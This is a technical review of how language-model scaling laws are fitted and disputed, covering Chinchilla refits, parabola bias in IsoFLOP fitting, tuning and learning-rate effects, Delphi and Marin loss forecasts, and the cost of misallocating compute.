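With α = 0.347 and β = 0.366, an s of 1.1 raises a from 0.51 to 0.54. Raising a to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported would require an s of about 2.6, which would make a tenfold difference in model size look 360-fold. No plausible error in counting Chinchilla's parameters is that large. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding matrix out of their count, which did exaggerate the size differences between their smallest models by this much.

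Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's recommendations. Their tests support this as far as parameter counts are concerned, but the tests left the measured losses unchanged, so they could not detect a training setting that made some of those losses too high.

### Why a parabola misses the lowest point

Approach 3 agrees with Approach 2 on the Chinchilla data once the search runs to completion, at least when the five unusual runs are excluded. Czech and colleagues show that Approach 2 also has faults, which appear even when the losses follow the Chinchilla formula exactly.

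Approach 2 fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve, but the curve is not a parabola. Let x be the natural logarithm of N/N*, so that x is zero at the best model size. Because compute is fixed, D falls as N rises, and the loss along the curve is

L = E + P·e^(−αx) + Q·e^(βx),

where P and Q are the size and data terms at the best size. The slope is zero at x = 0, so αP = βQ. Expanding the two exponentials around that point gives

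L ≈ L_min + (αP/2)·(α+β)·x² − (αP/6)·(α²−β²)·x³.

The squared term is symmetric about the minimum, but the cubed term makes the curve asymmetric unless α and β are equal. If α is larger, the curve is steeper on the small-model side. A parabola is symmetric, so the minimum of the best-fitting one shifts towards the flatter side and overestimates N*.

The size of the error follows from the same expansion. If a study trains 15 evenly spaced sizes (in logarithms), from N*/k to k·N*, the lowest point of the parabola is at about

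x = 0.11·(α−β)·(ln k)².

With the published Chinchilla exponents and model sizes from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best size, x is about 0.05, so the parabola overestimates the best model size by about 5% and underestimates the best number of tokens by about 5%. Czech and colleagues found the same 5% error in tokens in their simulations. The error fell to 0.3% when they narrowed the range to between half and twice the best size. On a much more lopsided surface, with α three times β, the wide range gave 23% too few tokens.

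This expression does not depend on compute, so the error is the same at every budget. The error therefore changes the intercept of the fitted line but not the exponent.

### Grids that drift off centre

Researchers have to choose which model sizes to train before they know the best one, so the range of sizes is often not centred on it. This causes an error even if α and β are equal. A parabola fitted to a narrow range far from the minimum uses the slope and curvature there to estimate where the minimum is. The true curvature changes between that range and the minimum, so the estimate is wrong.

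If α and β are both 0.31 and a narrow grid is centred on three times the best number of tokens, the parabola puts the minimum about 4% too high. On the lopsided surface, the same displacement gives an error of about 21%. Widening the grid reduces the error from poor centring because it includes more of the curve near the true minimum, but it increases the error from unequal exponents.

The displacement affects the exponent only if it changes with compute. Czech and colleagues simulated grids whose centres were correct at 10^17 FLOPs but drifted to three times the best number of tokens at 10^21. For very narrow grids, this drift adds only about 0.004 to the exponent for tokens if α and β are equal, and about 0.02 on the lopsided surface. Extrapolating the lopsided case to 10^24 FLOPs overestimates the best number of tokens by nearly 35%.

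These shifts are much smaller than those Porian and colleagues traced to warmup and batch size, so drifting grids cannot explain the difference between 0.73 and 0.50. The shifts matter when two careful studies differ by a few hundredths, or when someone extrapolates a fitted line over several orders of magnitude.

### The Llama 3 budget

Meta used Approach 2 to plan Llama 3 405B, which had a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Czech and colleagues digitised the IsoFLOP runs in Meta's report, the largest of which used 10^22 FLOPs, and applied the same method. They found that the optimal number of tokens grows as C^0.537, the same exponent Meta reported. This puts the exponent for parameters, *a*, at about 0.46.

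They then fitted the full loss surface to the same points and extended both fits to the final budget. Compared with Approach 3, Approach 2 recommends about 60% too many tokens and therefore a model about five-eighths of the best size. The effect on the loss is small, so they expressed it as wasted compute. They calculated the loss that Approach 2's allocation would reach, found the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best allocation, and counted the difference between the budgets as waste. The waste came to 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million by their estimate, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million (roughly 2% to 13% of the budget).

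A 60% error wastes only 6.5% of the compute because IsoFLOP curves are nearly flat close to their minimum. On the refitted Chinchilla surface, a model five-eighths of the best size would waste about 7.5%.

The 6.5% figure assumes that Approach 3 found the right answer, which nobody has tested by training a second model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Unequal exponents and drifting grids explain very little of the waste. When Czech and colleagues simulated the Llama 3 surface with a narrow grid that drifted threefold, the waste was only 0.2%, because α and β are nearly equal on that surface. They conclude that the real runs had larger problems than the simulated ones.

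Most of those problems came from a subset of the data. Czech and colleagues removed runs that lay much further from the minimum on one side than on the other, as well as whole budgets where the points did not curve clearly upwards. The two approaches then recommended almost the same allocation. On the Chinchilla runs, the same filters reduced the waste at Chinchilla's own budget from 37.9% to 12.5%. Filtering probably helps because a few noisy points on a nearly flat curve do not determine its minimum, yet Approach 2 gives such a budget the same weight as the others when it fits the final line.

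Approach 2 also uses data less efficiently than Approach 3. In simulations with equal exponents and perfectly centred grids, where Approach 2 has no bias, its estimates of the token exponent had about eight times the variance of Approach 3's. Approach 2 fits a parabola with three constants to each budget, so a study with nine budgets estimates 27 constants before it fits the line, whereas Approach 3 fits a single loss surface with five.

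The penalty can be larger for models that handle more than text, because their exponents often differ more. Czech and colleagues simulated the loss surface of a model trained on audio and text, with β about 1.6 times α, and found that Approach 2 would waste 8% of a compute budget the size of Llama 3's. The waste was 10% for a model trained on images and text, with β nearly twice α.

### Searching over two exponents instead of five constants

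Many researchers prefer Approach 2 because they consider fitting all five constants unreliable. Fitting them is difficult because the misfit is much more sensitive to some constants than to others. In an example by Czech and colleagues, it rose 350 billion times faster in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The steep directions are mostly changes in the exponents α and β, and the flat ones are changes in A and B. A search routine may therefore make good progress on the exponents and then stop while A and B are still wrong.

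Their remedy, variable projection, uses the fact that only α and β are exponents. Once these two are fixed, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known numbers for every run, and the loss surface is a weighted sum with unknown weights E, A and B. Ordinary least squares finds the best weights exactly, so the search covers only α and β. The method tries a 32 by 32 grid of pairs, solves for E, A and B at each, and refines the best pair. In the same example, the misfit over these two exponents rose only 11 times faster in the steepest direction than in the flattest.

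Czech and colleagues compared the methods on 9,216 artificial datasets with a true a of 0.25, a drifting grid and added noise. The table gives each method's largest error.

| Method | Largest error in a, relative to its true value |
|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 716% |
| Approach 3 from one random starting point | 296% |
| Approach 3 as Hoffmann and colleagues described it | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

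An error of 716% puts the exponent a outside its possible range of zero to one. The test was severe, with only two to four budgets and noise of 0.05 to 0.2 nats, compared with roughly 0.01 to 0.05 nats in the real studies examined. Variable projection and the full version of Approach 3 had about the same typical accuracy. The main lesson for users of Approach 3 is therefore to start the search from many points and keep E, A and B positive, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

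Least squares can be applied directly only if the fit minimises squared errors in the loss itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei object that the standard choice is a Huber loss on the logarithm, which gives less weight to outliers and, in their admittedly anecdotal experience, extrapolates better. On the Chinchilla data, minimising squared errors in the loss and in its logarithm gave values of a only 0.01 apart, but the five unusual runs show how much a few large errors can affect the fit.

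### Different forecasts from fits of the same runs

A more reliable search still returns only one set of constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei asked how much the forecasts could change under other constants that fit the runs at least as well as those chosen by the standard method. They used four published datasets: 123 Chinchilla runs, 133 Llama 3 runs, 149 runs from Apple and 81 from the open Delphi project.

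For each dataset, they first applied Approach 3 in nearly its original form, with 3,125 starting points, and recorded the misfit. They then searched for constants that fit at least as well but gave the highest or lowest possible predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. For the Chinchilla runs, this is 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, slightly more than the compute budget of Chinchilla itself. All predictions assumed 20 tokens per parameter.

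The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the highest and lowest forecasts by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

Gaps this wide can come from small differences in predicted loss, because the loss falls slowly at large scale. For example, at 9 × 10^23 FLOPs and 20 tokens per parameter, the refitted Chinchilla constants predict a loss of 1.962 nats, while the constants published in 2022 predict 1.907, only 0.055 lower. But under the 2022 constants, 2 × 10^23 FLOPs would be enough to reach 1.962 nats, so the two fits differ by a factor of 4.6 in the compute needed to reach that loss.

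The range from 14 to 146 is partly due to the standard search not finding the best constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei calculated that its misfit was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value, depending on the dataset. Where the standard fit was far from the best, many of the alternatives in the range are also poor fits, and a better search would rule them out. Using 32,768 starting points generally narrowed the range, but more starting points do not always help. On the Llama 3 runs, a search from 32 points found a better fit than the one from 3,125.

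The other problem is that the data may not be able to distinguish between good fits. To show this alone, Mlodozeniec and Frei made an artificial dataset of ten losses at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs and fitted a simpler law with three constants,

L = E + A/C^α.

Two of the fits had errors within 0.12% of each other, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the range differed by a factor of 75. A better search could not have settled which fit was right, because a 0.12% difference is not statistically meaningful with ten noisy points. The example is deliberately difficult because the losses came from a curve that bends in the middle, so one fit could follow the early slope and another the later one. It shows that a near-perfect fit can still leave the forecast uncertain, but not how uncertain the forecast is for Chinchilla or Llama 3.

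The allocation exponent *a* need not be as uncertain as these loss forecasts. If a higher E raises α and β by the same proportion, the predicted loss at large scale changes but *a* does not. In the Chinchilla refits, only β increased with E, so *a* increased too.

### How the bounds are certified

Ordinary search routines start somewhere and move downhill, so they cannot rule out a better fit elsewhere. Mlodozeniec and Frei use an older technique, branch and bound. It starts with one box that contains every allowed combination of constants, splits it into smaller boxes, and discards a box once it can prove that nothing inside is good enough.

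The proof requires a limit on how well any fit in a box could do. To get one, they rewrote the formula. If N_min is the smallest model in the data, the size term becomes

A/N^α = c·r^s, with c = A/N_min^α, r = e^(−α) and s = ln(N/N_min).

They rewrote the data term in the same way. Since s is never negative for the runs in the data, raising E, c or r never lowers a prediction. The lowest prediction in a box therefore comes from the corner where all the constants are smallest, and the highest from the opposite corner.

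Suppose the two corners of a box predict losses of 2.10 and 2.20 nats for a run whose measured loss was 2.35. Then every set of constants in the box misses that run by at least 0.15 nats. Adding up these minimum misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the misfit for any constants in the box. (The actual calculation uses the logarithms of the losses.) If the best fit found so far has a misfit below that bound, the computer discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test, and the bounds become tighter as the boxes shrink.

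The search stops when the lowest limit among the remaining boxes is close enough to the best fit found to guarantee that no other fit is better by more than the chosen margin. A variant of the method finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all fits within a given margin of the best. For the artificial dataset, it proved that every fit within 1% of the best predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 300 times the range. Each of these searches took less than a minute.

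The guarantee applies only inside the starting box, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of constants. For the five constants of the Chinchilla surface, Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify how close a fit was to the best possible one, which gave the figures of 2% and 180%. They didn't have enough compute to certify the range of forecasts, so they found the 14-fold and 146-fold gaps with an ordinary search. The true gaps for fits at least as good as the standard one could therefore be wider, but not narrower.

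The 1% margin is also arbitrary, so it may include implausible fits and exclude plausible ones. To set it properly, researchers would need to know how much the loss varies between runs with different random seeds, but the four datasets have only one run at each point. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that repeating the experiments could change both the best fit and the set of fits close to it.

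## Varying the recipe on purpose: studies of 2025 and 2026

Refits are limited to existing runs and the settings the original researchers chose. Several groups have since trained new models, deliberately varying the recipe to see how much the fitted law changes and whether it still predicts the results of larger runs.

### Gaps in the published methods

Comparing the recipes behind published laws would take less compute than training new models, but few papers describe their recipes fully. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that 45 fit a numerical scaling law. They also counted how many papers reported each part of the method.

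| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definition of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured losses or saved models | 17 |

The first row covers the whole training set-up and doesn't count batch size or learning-rate schedule separately, so a paper may be among the 40 without giving both. The 23 papers that don't describe their curve fitting are also a serious gap. The error in the original Chinchilla fit came from averaging over runs instead of summing, and nobody could find such an error from a paper that omits its fitting method.

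Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used fitted their law to fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also found that most papers did not meaningfully check their law, for example by predicting the loss of a larger model.

### Which runs enter the fit

Li and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by refitting the loss surface many times, changing one choice at a time. They used the 245 digitised Chinchilla runs, the models of Porian and colleagues, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

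One test restricted the fit to runs within a certain range of tokens per parameter. Using only runs with at most 18, the fit put the best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOPs. Using only runs with at least 22, it put the best ratio above 22. Researchers who train only on the side of 20 where they expect the optimum can therefore find it there. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also changed the predicted ratio a lot.

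Another test forced the size and data exponents to be equal, as some later studies do. The fitted law then came close to the Chinchilla law on all three datasets. This is weak support for Chinchilla, because equal exponents fix the allocation exponent at one half, whatever the losses are.

In *Gemstones* (2025), McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also varied the shape of the models. Most scaling studies keep the ratio of width to depth within a narrow range so that only model size changes. The 22 Gemstones models have about 50 million, 100 million, 500 million, 1 billion or 2 billion parameters, with 11 widths from 256 to 3,072 and between 3 and 80 layers. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Including the extra runs described below, the team saved more than 4,000 checkpoints (copies of a model partway through training).

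The varied shapes caused a problem for Approach 1, which fits a line to the models with the lowest loss at each compute budget. Some shapes are never the best at any budget, and those that are best at some budget are far apart. At budgets between them, the model with the lowest loss is often a poor choice. McLeish and colleagues instead fitted the line only to points where the loss curves touch their lower convex hull, which is like a string pulled tight underneath them.

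The table gives the allocation exponents from this method and from Approach 3. All of them count the embedding parameters.

| Runs in the fit | Approach 1 with convex hull | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, constant learning rate | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| After 120 billion tokens only | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| With cooldown | 0.597 | 0.699 |

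For a 1,000-fold increase in compute, the lowest exponent in the table gives a model 24 times larger and the highest gives one 249 times larger. In the first row alone, two methods applied to the same training runs give exponents that differ by 0.24.

The exponent of 0.799 probably comes from the selection of checkpoints. After 120 billion tokens, even the largest model has trained on 60 tokens per parameter, and the smallest on 2,400. Every available checkpoint is past the Chinchilla ratio, so the best one at a given compute budget is usually the largest model that can reach 120 billion tokens. The token count then stays near that minimum while model size grows almost in proportion to compute, which pushes the exponent towards one.

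A limit on model size has the opposite effect. The largest Gemstones run used about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for that budget would have 5.9 billion parameters, but the largest one available had 2 billion. This may be why the Approach 1 exponent rises from 0.458 to 0.499 when the fit leaves out the later part of training.

Approach 3 is less sensitive to these limits because it fits all the runs instead of only the best ones. But its exponents are all well above one half, while Porian and colleagues and Ajroldi and colleagues got values near one half from tuned runs. One possible cause is the batch size, which McLeish and colleagues fixed at 4 million tokens for every model, with AdamW β2 at 0.95. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model trains for only about 240 steps and the largest for about 9,500. When Porian and colleagues corrected a similar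 imbalance, their exponent fell by about 0.1. Gemstones has no runs with other batch sizes, so its data cannot confirm this explanation.

The choice of models also matters. McLeish and colleagues picked five Gemstones models that closely resembled five Chinchilla models in size and shape, matched their training token counts, and fitted each set with Approach 3.

| Dataset | Exponent from all runs | Exponent from the matched runs |
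|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, digitised | 0.513 | 0.612 |
| Gemstones | 0.697 | 0.632 |

The gap between the two datasets shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02. If this holds up, most of the disagreement between Gemstones and Chinchilla comes from which runs each study includes, and little comes from differences in text, architecture and schedule. Five models are too few to be confident of that, and the close match may be partly luck. The Chinchilla row is stronger evidence that the choice of runs matters, because its exponent moved by 0.10 with no change to any training run.

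### Changing the learning rate

McLeish and colleagues also trained every model for 100 billion tokens at half its usual learning rate. The fair comparison is with the first 100 billion tokens of the main runs. Halving the rate changed the exponent by 0.01 under Approach 1 and by 0.02 under Approach 3.

Li and colleagues found that the learning rate had a much larger effect. In their models, the best rate was 0.004 at 12 million parameters and 0.001 at 1 billion. They fitted one law to runs that used the best rate for each model and number of tokens, and others to runs that all used the same rate. The resulting laws differed greatly.

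These findings are compatible. The main Gemstones runs already adjusted the learning rate for model size, so halving it changed every model's rate by the same factor. In the other study, using 0.001 for every model gives the largest model its best rate but the smallest only a quarter of its best rate. That error varies with model size, so it can change the slope of the fitted line.

Li and colleagues also found that the runs with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 gave the smallest fitting error, smaller than that of the tuned runs. The runs with a fixed rate of 0.004 gave the law closest to Chinchilla's. So neither a tight fit nor agreement with a well-known result is evidence of good tuning. Pooling the runs from all learning rates gave nearly the same law as choosing the best rate each time, possibly because the Huber loss gives less weight to the worst runs.

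For the cooldown test, McLeish and colleagues took checkpoints at every 10 billion tokens up to 100 billion and trained each for a further 10% while lowering the learning rate to zero. Approach 3 gave an exponent of 0.699 with or without the cooldown. The Approach 1 exponent rose from 0.499 to 0.597, but the cooled models start at 11 billion tokens, which is 220 tokens per parameter for the smallest. This late start creates a milder version of the selection effect behind the 0.799, so the rise may have little to do with decay. The Approach 3 result agrees with Porian and colleagues, who found that matching the decay to each run hardly changed the allocation.

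### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues argue that tuning, rather than size, is to blame for the unreliability that many researchers see in scaling laws from models below about 100 million parameters. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 and 134 million, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. At each scale they tried many random combinations of training settings and used the best.

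| Configurations tried at each scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need this much searching because few configurations work well for them. The share of random configurations that finished within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration for the smallest model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smallest model needs about 16 tries to reach 73%.

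Equal tuning effort at every scale is therefore a hidden confounder. A researcher who tries four configurations for each model will overstate the loss of small models more than that of large ones, so the fitted loss will fall too steeply with scale.

Sixteen tries are still far too few, because 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard. At about four characters per token, it equals nearly 0.3 nats per token. IsoFLOP curves are so shallow that errors a tenth as large can distort an estimate of the best model size.

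Lourie and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simple picture of the loss near the best configuration. Suppose that γ settings matter there, and that the loss rises with the square of the distance r from the best combination. A random configuration lands within r of the best with a probability proportional to r^γ. After M tries, the closest one is typically at a distance proportional to M^(−1/γ), and its extra loss is

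extra loss ∝ M^(−2/γ).

Four times as many tries halve the extra loss if four settings matter, and cut it to a sixteenth if only one does. Lourie and colleagues estimated γ at each scale and found that it fell towards one as models grew, while the amount of data had less effect. Larger models are easier to tune because fewer settings matter and more of the configurations are good.

This suggests spending most of the tries on the smallest models, which also need the least compute per try. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows as the square of size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so 256 tries at 4 million parameters use less than half a percent of the compute of that one run. They derived a formula for dividing a budget of tries across scales, but have not yet run an experiment designed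 with it.

They also tested refinements to the fitting method, judging each by its squared error on the 268-million-parameter model. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data, instead of only for each scale, halved this error. Adding learning-rate decay reduced it by 98%, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. Forcing the two exponents to be equal helped slightly on the test model but hurt on the validation models.

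Lourie and colleagues found a large benefit from learning-rate decay, but they measured how well a fit predicts loss. Their result is therefore compatible with Porian and colleagues' experiments and with Gemstones, where decay had little effect on how the best model size grows with compute.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

The 268-million-parameter test model is eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. To examine extrapolation to even larger models, Lourie and colleagues made several independent fits, each from 128 runs at four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near this size range but diverged at larger sizes, because their estimates of the irreducible loss E varied widely.

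The refitted Chinchilla constants give a rough idea of why E is so hard to estimate from small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, they predict a loss of about 4.2 nats for a 34-million-parameter model. E is 43% of that loss, so the other terms can offset an error in E. For a 25-billion-parameter model, E is almost 90% of the loss, so the other terms are too small to offset much of an error.

A comparison of two architectures shows how this can change a conclusion. The original transformer had layers that rescaled its internal values after each block of computation (post-norm), while most current models place these layers before each block (pre-norm). Lourie and colleagues fitted a law for each design at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked both at 134 million. Pre-norm did better over the range they trained. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed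 at a larger scale, beyond which post-norm had the lower predicted loss. When they gave both designs the same irreducible loss, pre-norm kept its lead.

Both versions predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the data gave no clear basis for choosing between them. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm partly for other reasons, including that post-norm was harder to tune at every stage. They recommend comparing designs at scales near the data and using the shape of the fitted law as one piece of evidence, instead of picking the design with the lowest extrapolated loss.

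### The Delphi forecast

Marin, a project that develops language models in public, extrapolated much further with its Delphi suite of models. According to the model card, *About Delphi* (2026), a law fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%. The largest run used 10^23 FLOPs, 300 times the largest budget in the fit. Marin registered the forecast in advance, which matters because researchers who already know the result can choose, from many reasonable fits, one that matches it.

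The runs all use one recipe to convert a compute budget into a full set of training settings. The final model has 25.0 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter. The smaller runs form IsoFLOP curves that include models far from the best ratio of tokens to parameters. For example, the model in Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* was trained on only about one token per parameter.

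Several parts of the recipe remove errors that affected earlier studies. The learning rate rises over the first 10% of every run and falls to zero over the last 20%, so warmup takes up the same share of a short run as of a long one. The peak rate also depends on the number of training tokens T, through the factor

(T0/T)^0.3, with T0 = 2.5 billion tokens.

For the largest run, this factor is 0.19. Other parts of the rule adjust the rate for model and batch size. The run's step and token counts imply a batch of 2,048 sequences, or 8.4 million tokens, compared with a reference batch of 64. If both figures count sequences of the same length, the batch grew 32-fold while the data grew 251-fold, so batch size scaled roughly as D^0.63. This exponent lies between those of the Step Law and DeepSeek's law, though two points are not enough to establish it.

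Delphi uses AdamH instead of AdamW. AdamH is a version of Adam that keeps the norm of each weight matrix at its initial value. This makes weight decay unnecessary, so Marin drops it from the recipe. AdamW users have to adjust that setting for batch size and training length. The model card does not list a value for β2.

On the refitted Chinchilla surface, a model of this size trained on this much text would have a loss of about 2.03 nats, so the forecast's 0.2% error is about 0.004 nats. At that point on the surface, changing compute by about 11% would change the loss by the same amount. The forecast was very accurate compared with the gap between the published and refitted Chinchilla constants, whose predicted losses for the same run differ by 0.04 nats, ten times the forecast's error.

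An accurate loss forecast is much weaker evidence about the allocation exponent, because loss changes so little near the best model size. If the exponent in Delphi's recipe were wrong by 0.1, the model would be about 1.8 times too large or too small after a 300-fold extrapolation in compute. On the refitted Chinchilla surface, that would raise the loss by only 0.2%.

The success also depended on which fit Marin registered, since Mlodozeniec and Frei got very different forecasts from fits that matched the Delphi runs about equally well. Marin's choice worked at this scale, but one accurate forecast doesn't show how often the same procedure would succeed.

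Marin also forecasts scores on benchmarks such as MMLU. It first predicts a smooth quantity, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, then converts it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. Accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs even while the probabilities improve, so the small models' accuracy shows almost no trend to fit directly.

### Carrying a law to a new recipe

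Marin has since changed its recipe, which tests how much carries over. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a later model that also used 10^23 FLOPs. It is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion. Its loss came within 1% of a forecast registered in advance.

Predicting loss to within 1% is still useful, but less impressive than it sounds. At a loss near 2 nats, 1% is 0.02 nats, which can correspond to a factor of about 1.7 in compute on the refitted Chinchilla surface.

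The new design was also 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient on the hardware Marin used, so Marin needed a new law for it. If the first figure means that the design reaches the same loss with 6.7 times less compute, the old law would have overestimated its loss by roughly 0.06 nats, or 3%.

The next model changed the recipe again. It has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that its training on 18 trillion tokens finished on 5 November 2026. The table compares its settings with those of the largest Delphi run.

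| Setting | Delphi, 25 billion parameters | Marin 535B-A23B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser for most weight matrices | AdamH | MuonH |
| Warmup | 10% of the run | 1% of the run |
| Decay | To zero over the last 20% | To 5% of the peak over the rest of the run |
| Batch size | 8.4 million tokens | 46.1 million tokens |
| Learning rate as data grows | T^(−0.3) | T^(−0.346) |

MuonH combines Muon, another optimiser, with the same constraint on matrix size as AdamH. Marin fitted a new learning-rate rule for this recipe, in which the learning rate varies with separate powers of training tokens (T) and model width, and increases with the square root of batch size. The old and new rules use similar powers of T, but from 2.5 billion to 18 trillion tokens the small difference between them changes the learning rate by a factor of 1.5.

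Marin also published a forecast for this run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the forecast as a specific score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of how well a model predicts text. A few weeks into training, Hall reported that the run was in line with predictions. The full run is a harder test than Delphi's because the developers changed the mix of training text and lengthened the context during training.

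A new recipe might only shift the curve, or it might change the curve's exponents. Liu and Gore's theory predicts that exponents should hardly differ between language models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports evidence against this. The largest changes came from models that grow during training, for example by passing text through the same layers more times as training proceeds. One such model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the CORE set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute, and the advantage increased with scale. A smaller change, which feeds the normalised output of an earlier block back into the network, also raised the exponent of loss against compute.

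These exponents describe how fast loss falls, so they do not directly give a new allocation exponent. If a model grows during training, its compute per token also changes, so C = 6ND with a single N no longer applies. But if the result is right, a developer who adopts such a design cannot assume that an old law needs only a new coefficient.

*Universal scaling law* (2026) proposes a common framework for different architectures, optimisers and training settings. It combines conventional scaling laws with optimisation theory and a rescaling that brings the training curves of different runs together, and it covers loss, benchmark results and weight size throughout training. A formula that works for many recipes could make their results easier to compare, but its constants could still differ between recipes, as α and β already do among studies that use the Chinchilla formula.

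## What the disputed exponents do to forecasts of AI progress

Developers and forecasters use fitted scaling laws to choose N and D for a planned run, to predict the loss of a larger run, and to express better algorithms as compute saved. These uses depend on different parts of the formula. The allocation exponent a sets how the best model size grows, while the loss of the best model follows

L = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β),

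where K is a constant. A fit can therefore give the right size for the next model and still predict its loss badly.

### The cost of a wrong model size

At Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs, the surface that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in 2024 has its lowest loss at 73 billion parameters. The size term then contributes 0.0803 nats and the data term 0.0764. A model k times as large trains on 1/k as many tokens, so its loss is

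L = 1.817 + 0.0803·k^(−0.348) + 0.0764·k^0.366.

The table's last column gives the share of the budget a developer could have saved by reaching the same loss with a model of the best size.

| Model size relative to the best | Parameters | Extra loss (nats) | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 7.3 billion | 0.055 | 82% |
| Half | 37 billion | 0.005 | 16% |
| Twice | 146 billion | 0.005 | 16% |
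| Ten times | 730 billion | 0.057 | 82% |

Moderate errors cost little because the IsoFLOP curve is flat at its minimum, so the extra loss grows only with the square of the error. For small errors, the wasted share of compute is about

(α+β)·(ln k)²/2,

so a 20% error in model size wastes only about 1%. The share is the same at every budget, because the size and data terms of the best model shrink in proportion as compute grows.

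Suppose a developer's fitted line gives the right model size at one compute budget, and the developer extends it to a budget 1,000 times larger. An exponent that is too high by 0.05 makes the model 41% too large and wastes about 4% of the compute. Using Kaplan's 0.73 where this surface gives 0.51 makes the model 4.6 times too large and wastes 55%. The disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla was therefore large enough to waste much of a developer's compute, but a gap of a few hundredths between two careful refits hardly matters for choosing a model size.

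Developers also depart from the optimum on purpose. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained relative to Chinchilla, because a smaller model needs less compute during reinforcement learning and when serving users. At a fixed budget, 100 times as many tokens per parameter means the model is a tenth of the optimal size. By the table, this raises the loss by 0.055 nats, while each generated token takes roughly a tenth of the compute. The loss estimate is rough, because few of the Chinchilla runs were anywhere near 1,800 tokens per parameter. The allocation exponent alone is of little help to a developer making this trade, who needs the whole loss surface.

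### Turning loss into compute

Loss forecasts can be accurate, as Delphi's was, but translating a loss into compute turns small errors into large ones. Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the same translation, because they measure how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the loss of an older one. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Rahman, Guo and colleagues (2024) used over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of test text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They extended the Chinchilla formula so that parameters and data could become more effective over time. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, a halving time of 8 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 33,000. The factor is about 380 for a halving time of 14 months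 and about 17 million for 5 months.

The constants of the scaling law affect how much progress a given fall in loss represents. The table uses three published fits to convert a fall from 2.10 to 2.05 nats into compute.

| Fit | Irreducible loss E | Exponent γ | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | None | 0.057 | 1.5-fold |
| Chinchilla, as published | 1.69 | 0.155 | 2.3-fold |
| Chinchilla, as refitted | 1.82 | 0.178 | 3.0-fold |

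A higher γ alone would make the saving smaller, since each doubling of compute would lower the loss by more. The higher E outweighs this effect because, when less of the loss is reducible, a fall of 0.05 nats removes a larger share of the reducible part. Rahman and colleagues fitted their law to their own evaluations, so these figures do not carry over to their estimate, but any such estimate depends on how much of the loss is reducible.

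### Better allocation as algorithmic progress

A better split between N and D also counts as progress on this measure, because it reaches the same loss with less compute. The next table shows how much compute a developer would have saved by switching from the adjusted Kaplan law to the refitted Chinchilla surface. The calculation assumes that C_min is half the compute.

| Compute budget (FLOPs) | Size under the adjusted Kaplan law | Best size on the refitted surface | Compute saved |
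|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.87 billion | 0.85 billion | Almost none |
| 10^22 | 25 billion | 9 billion | 1.4-fold |
| 10^24 | 725 billion | 96 billion | 3.9-fold |
| 10^26 | 21 trillion | 1 trillion | 17-fold |

The last row lies far beyond the data used to fit either law. The savings are also calculated as if developers had followed Kaplan's law exactly, but DeepMind made Gopher smaller than the law's optimum. The same calculation gives Gopher a saving of about twofold.

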